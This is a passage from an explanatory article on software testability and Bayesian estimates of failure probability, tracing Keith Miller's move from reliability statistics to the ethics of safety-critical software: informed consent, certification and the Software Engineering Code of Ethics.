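Bertolino and Strigini's formula for the expected probability of failure shows how the two effects combine. Suppose three programs each have a 1 percent prior chance of being fault-free, and each passes 1,000 tests:

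| Probability of failure per run if faulty | Chance of being fault-free after 1,000 passes | Expected probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 2.7% | 0.00097 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.00004 |

The second program is more likely than the first to be fault-free, but its expected probability of failure is almost ten times higher. Only the third program, which is a hundred times as testable as the first, has a lower expected probability of failure than the first. If it still contains a fault, though, it will fail once in every hundred runs. With more tests or a higher prior, a smaller increase in testability is enough to lower the expected probability of failure.

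A developer can avoid this trade-off by making faults easier to see in testing without making failures more common in use. Bertolino and Strigini therefore redefine testability as the probability that the oracle rejects a test, given that the program is faulty. An oracle that inspects the stored number in the division program would reject every test, although only 2 percent of outputs are wrong. The program's testability would be 1 under their definition and 0.02 under Voas and Miller's. An imperfect oracle can instead make testability lower than the failure rate.

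They recommend assertions, which are automatic checks on a program's internal data, or several independently written versions of the program whose outputs the system compares. If programmers remove the assertions before release, the released program is no longer the one they tested. They can instead leave the assertions in, or run the program with and without them on the same inputs and investigate any difference.

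On this reading, much of Voas and Miller's design advice still holds, since returning more internal state to a tester does no harm in itself. But removing an operation that absorbs errors can do harm, because more errors then reach the output in use.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Even the revised definition requires a number, and Bertolino and Strigini conclude that nobody has a trustworthy way to obtain one for critical software. Small artificial changes may imitate mistakes in a short procedure well enough. In large, mature systems, many failures come from mismatches between modules or from one module interfering with another's data, and these are hard to imitate. Assuming a single fault also leaves out the possibility that faults mask one another, as two did in the earlier example.

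Debugging makes testability even harder to estimate. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that rarely cause failures. Testability therefore tends to fall as the program improves. Small programs of very high quality are the most plausibly free of faults, but they have had few faults from which to judge what a remaining one would be like.

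Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, also object to treating *h* as a firm lower limit. Doing so amounts to adopting a prior that gives zero probability to any failure rate between zero and *h*, and no later evidence can change that.

Voas and Miller had dealt with parts of this criticism beforehand. According to Bertolino and Strigini, Voas and Miller's 1994 paper on assertions recommended monitoring a program's internal state and counted a failed assertion as a failure during testing. With a colleague, C. C. Michael, Voas and Miller also revised the squeeze play in "Confidently Assessing a Zero Probability of Software Failure", adding a correction for possible errors in *h*. Neither change supplies the missing prior or removes the danger of making faulty programs fail more often. Al-Khanjari and Woodward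 mentioned no reply from Voas or Miller when they summarised the criticism in 2003.

Sensitivity analysis also has less demanding uses. It can direct inspectors to code where random tests are likely to miss faults, even if the scores are only roughly right. Voas and Miller also suggest that when a program fails very rarely, programmers should look for the cause in locations whose scores are close to the observed failure rate. They report that scores and faults matched well in several preliminary experiments.

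Bertolino and Strigini suggest running the calculation backwards when deciding whether to accept a program. An assessor who wants to be 99 percent sure after T passed tests can work out what prior would justify that confidence, then decide whether anyone could reasonably hold it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) continued the Bayesian work on systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", using evidence of failure-free operation. They, too, found it difficult to express what an assessor believes before seeing that evidence.

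## From reliability estimates to the ethics of safety-critical software

An estimate of how often a program will fail does not settle whether anyone should release it. Miller says this gap led him to ethics. In an interview for the *Outstanding Service Award (2006)* from SIGCAS, the computers-and-society group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), he recalled that his work on testing kept raising questions his reliability formulas couldn't answer. His main example was "How good is good enough?" His wife had a doctorate in bioethics and he came from a religious family, so ethics seemed a natural place to look. He then heard of a book by Deborah Johnson, contacted her and became, in his word, a "disciple". University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010) similarly says that he turned to philosophy because mathematics alone could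 not answer the question.

### Ethics and testing in parallel

Miller published on ethics more than two years before he published on testing. His article on teaching ethics to computer science students appeared in August 1988. The first testing paper in his list of journal articles, on where faults can hide, appeared in March 1991, and the earliest in his list of conference proceedings dates from that May.

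This does not contradict his account. He was consulting for NASA throughout the 1980s, and a researcher can worry about a question for years before writing a paper on it. But his work on ethics clearly overlapped with his work on the statistics. In May 1991, the month of that first conference paper on testing, he also presented "Informed consent and the software engineer", so he had the idea behind his best-known proposal about software sales before the group published its formulas for the probability of failure.

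Collins and Miller's *Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals* (1992), published in the same month as those formulas, offers a method for making ethical decisions quickly. Robert Collins had previously worked with Miller on Fortran programming. They compare their guidelines to a paramedic's training, which helps someone act sensibly in an emergency but does not replace a doctor. The guidelines help a computer professional organise the facts of a dilemma. Collins and Miller try them on two realistic cases and leave deeper analysis to professional ethicists.

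### How good is good enough?

Miller published *How Good Is Good Enough?* with Collins, Spielman and Wherry in January 1994. The question in its title concerns two decisions, when to release software and how to protect people from the errors that remain. The second decision would matter even if the code were perfect, because a program that matches a perfect specification can still do harm when someone uses it wrongly. The probability of failure that Miller's group estimated does not include such mistakes.

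The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, shows that safety can depend on more than the code. Between 1985 and 1987 it killed three patients and seriously injured three others, according to Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*. Its software contained serious errors, but the machine also displayed cryptic and misleading messages to its operators, and its engineers had left out the hardware safety mechanisms that earlier versions had. Those mechanisms might have prevented the same software errors from hurting anyone.

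The 1994 article draws its moral argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for rules of conduct that suit a society whose members cooperate but also have conflicting interests. Software providers and users are in that position. In the article, a provider can be a manufacturer or a single programmer, and a user can be a secretary with a word processor, a pilot flying by computer or an engineer in a nuclear power plant.

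Rawls's best-known device is to ask what rules people would accept if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. For software, this means choosing a standard for release before knowing whether one will be the seller, the pilot or a passenger. A seller who knows their role may accept a risk they would refuse as a passenger. People who have no part in the sale count too. The article discusses the January 1990 failure in AT&T's network, which crippled its long-distance service. The callers had no say in whether the software was ready.

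Loui and Miller later listed three ways to judge an action: by whether its good consequences outweigh the bad ones, by whether the person acting would trade places with someone affected, and by whether everyone in a similar situation could act the same way. A probability of failure helps mainly with the first. It helps somewhat with the second, since people would want to know the risk before agreeing to trade places, but knowing the risk isn't enough to decide whether to agree.

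### What the numbers leave open

A reliability estimate can leave open whether to use a program, even for someone who cares only about consequences. Suppose a hospital's current method of calculating doses produces a harmful dose once in 5,000 treatments. A new program has passed 10,000 realistic random tests, and any failure would be harmful. With a uniform prior, the program's expected probability of failure is about one in 10,000, half the current rate. But its 95 percent upper bound is about three in 10,000, above the current rate, and there is a 14 percent chance that the program is more dangerous than the current method.

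The expected value supports releasing the program, but the bound supports waiting. The calculations are all correct, so more arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement. Waiting can also harm patients. If the program fails only once in 10,000 treatments, the hospital will harm one extra patient in every 10,000 while it continues with the old method. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the uncertainty, and the patients have more at stake in that decision than the programmers do.

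A single figure can also hide who bears the risk. In the earlier landing example, where a tenth of landings were gusty, the overall expected probability of failure was 0.002, but the estimate for a gusty landing was almost nine times the estimate for a calm one. A regulator who set a limit of 0.0025 for the average landing would approve the program, even though people who regularly flew to a windy airport would face an estimated risk far above that limit.

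The program never failed in either kind of weather, so the whole difference in this example comes from the number of tests. When testers with a limited budget choose which conditions to test, they are also choosing whose safety they will know least about. Testing in proportion to expected use is sensible for estimating average reliability, but it leaves the weakest evidence for people in unusual conditions. The insurance model that Miller helped to develop has a similar limitation, because a premium can cover the cost of compensating victims even if it was unfair to expose them to the risk.

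### What testers are responsible for

Loui and Miller imagine a tester who does not adequately test a new module for a telephone switching system. The module fails and people lose their service. The tester did not intend the harm but is morally responsible for it. They add that a lack of bad consequences does not excuse recklessness or negligence, so a careless tester is still at fault even if the module never fails.

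The statistics give some support to judging testers by their care as well as their results. If a fault causes one failure in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs ten tests will miss it 99.9 percent of the time, and one who runs a thousand will still miss it about 90 percent of the time. Both will probably pass the program, and the same accident may follow, but the second tester had much better reason to trust the program.

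But the example assumes that we know how much testing is enough. A thousand tests may be plenty for a game but far too few for an aircraft. If the number depends on what could go wrong and who could be harmed, then deciding what is enough is partly an ethical judgement, and the example leaves Miller's original question unanswered.

Loui and Miller also argue that people remain responsible even when many others share the responsibility. Team members answer to one another and to the people their work affects. A tester who thinks the evidence is too weak therefore can't simply leave the matter to whoever signs the release.

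### Software informed consent

No test can show that a program is perfect, which raises the question of what its seller should promise. In *Software informed consent*, Miller (1998) considers selling software "as is", with a total guarantee, or with something in between. He proposes to borrow informed consent from medicine, where a doctor explains the risks of a treatment and the patient decides whether to accept them. Developers cannot honestly offer a total guarantee because they cannot deliver perfect software, but they can give buyers useful statistical predictions about its reliability. The subtitle replaces *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", with *docete emptorem*, "teach the buyer".

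The 1998 article explicitly connects Miller's two fields. It cites both the 1992 formulas and *How Good Is Good Enough?*, and its argument depends on being able to say something quantitative about software that is probably imperfect.

Loui and Miller say developers should explain the software's risks in terms that customers can understand, including the likelihoods of known faults and the probability that undiscovered ones remain. Buyers would then have a better chance of making a reasonable decision before they pay. Loui and Miller want developers to be especially candid about safety-critical software. They also note that informed consent requires continuing research into finding faults and measuring risk, which makes research on testing part of what developers owe to buyers.

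The probability that undiscovered faults remain is a poor figure to use, though. Loui and Miller themselves think it reasonable to assume that all software has errors. If so, the probability is close to 100 percent for almost any sizeable program, which would not help a buyer choose between two of them. A lower estimate depends on how likely the program was to be free of faults before testing, as Bertolino and Strigini's criticism of the squeeze play showed. A buyer would learn more from the expected probability of failure in their own use of the software, together with a description of what a failure could do.

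That figure also needs explaining, because sellers who started with different priors could correctly calculate figures almost a hundred times apart from the same thousand passed tests. A seller who reported only the lowest would be using a prior chosen to flatter the product. Proper disclosure would therefore have to include the prior, the number of tests, the input distribution and some account of how the oracle checked the outputs.

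### Can buyers judge the evidence?

Few buyers could understand all that. David Platt, a programming teacher and author, calls informed consent in computing "a myth". He argues that developers are the experts, and that they abdicate their responsibility if they ask for guidance from users who cannot possibly know. Platt was criticizing companies that use consent as an excuse, not replying to Miller, but his criticism applies to any version of the proposal that lets a developer give buyers a page of statistics and then blame them for accepting the risk.

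gnovis' *Disclosure vs Consent* observes that most people don't read ordinary software agreements, and that most of those who tried would not understand the legal language. Sometimes customers could not have read the terms before buying. Cem Kaner's *Software Customer Bill of Rights* (2003) recalls a case in which an American appeals court refused to enforce terms that a publisher had made available only after the customer had ordered, paid for and received the software. Kaner thought customers' rights had eroded dramatically in the ten years since.

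Miller's requirement that explanations be understandable addresses the complaint about legal language. It does less about the lack of expertise, and Loui and Miller accept that only other professionals can fully judge professional work. Still, a patient who could not evaluate a clinical trial can decide whether a one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious side effect is worth taking. Consent can work similarly for software if someone competent has checked the figure and the buyer has a real choice. The buyer's consent should not relieve the developer of the duty to make the software as safe as they reasonably can.

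People who never had a choice present a harder problem. An airline can agree to a stated risk when it buys a flight-control system, but its passengers have not seen the figures, and the people under the flight path are not customers at all. The airline's consent cannot justify the risk to them. Loui and Miller answer that professionals owe a duty of safety to the public, whether or not the public is their client. This seems right, but then informed consent can settle only part of the original question, and some other rule has to limit the risks that buyers may accept on behalf of other people.

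The duty to the public can also set professionals against their employers. Loui and Miller describe three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system near San Francisco who found deficiencies in the automatic train control in the early 1970s. Their managers did nothing, so they went to a member of the board, who told the newspapers. The engineers lost their jobs and were never reinstated, even after an accident proved their concerns valid.

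### Certification

An independent certifier could examine the evidence on the buyer's behalf. Miller worked on both the technical and ethical sides of this idea. In October 1991, he, Voas and Payne presented a paper on using sensitivity analysis in certification testing. He and Voas discussed the ethics in *An ethical can of worms for software certifiers* (1999), and Voas and Miller (2006) returned to the subject in *Software certification services*, whose subtitle refers to encouraging trust and "reasonable expectations". Given the authors and dates, the testing research probably influenced these later articles, but the evidence is weaker than for the 1998 proposal, where the citations show the link.

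A certificate based on tests can't establish beyond doubt that a program is safe. Under the 99 percent standard from the nuclear shutdown case, a program slightly worse than the target of one failure in a thousand demands still has about a 1 percent chance of passing. If developers submitted 500 such programs, a certifier would approve about five without making any mistake. A certifier who lets buyers believe that a certificate puts safety beyond doubt has misled them.

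Certifiers can also have a conflict of interest, which Loui and Miller define as a personal or financial interest that may interfere with someone's professional judgement. A certifier paid by the developer has such an interest, since developers may prefer certifiers who approve their products. Loui and Miller say that a person with a conflict should usually hand the decision to somebody else. This does not help much if the developer pays the next certifier too. Certifiers may also have tools to sell. Voas's company sold PISCES, and Miller consulted for the company until 1999. A certificate ought to disclose such connections alongside the test results.

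In 2006, Miller and Voas also published an article called *Software test cases: is one ever enough?* Under the formulas from 1992, a program that has passed one test still has an expected probability of failure of one in three, assuming a uniform prior. A single test would be enough to rule out faults only if every fault the program might contain would make it fail on every input. This is the extreme case of the squeeze play, and a certifier could rarely, if ever, defend that assumption for a program of practical size.

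### The Software Engineering Code

Miller influenced professional standards more directly by helping to draft the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, which he also wrote about with Donald Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson in 1997 and 1999. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved the code. Loui and Miller call it the first code to focus exclusively on software engineers. It has eight principles, and its longer version applies them to particular situations.

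Several of its clauses concern testing. Engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. They should ensure adequate testing, debugging and review. They should say how uncertain their quality estimates are and avoid misleading or doubtful claims about their software. They should also tell the appropriate people about any danger they reasonably believe the software poses to users or the public.

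These clauses fit Miller's other work closely. The one about uncertainty could almost be a rule for reporting the probability of failure, and the one about danger resembles informed consent extended to the public. But the Code was a joint effort, so the resemblance does not show that Miller wrote these clauses. It also does not show that his research inspired them, because many software engineers who had never read the 1992 paper would have agreed with them.

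The Code sets no limit on the probability of failure, and words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much to the engineer's judgment. Loui and Miller regard this as unavoidable, because a code has to use general language that people interpret in each case. But the Code's requirement of a well-founded belief is stricter than it may look. If software must fail less than once in a billion hours, Butler and Finelli's calculations imply that testing alone cannot justify such a belief. An engineer would also need other good evidence, or a design in which a software failure does not lead to disaster. An engineer who has neither has a reason under the Code to refuse approval, however many tests the program has passed.

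Miller returned to aircraft in 2020 with *The Boeing 737 MAX*, written with Joseph Herkert and Jason Borenstein after two crashes killed 346 people. The explanations they consider include design flaws in new flight-control software, Boeing's lack of openness about it, and inadequate monitoring by the Federal Aviation Administration during certification. Before the first crash, Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In both crashes, a wrong sensor reading caused the software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software was largely doing what its designers had specified, so an oracle that compared its outputs with the specification could have passed it every time.

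In a 2006 interview with SIGCAS, Miller still called "How good is good enough?" an open and important question, although he expected others to find it less pressing.
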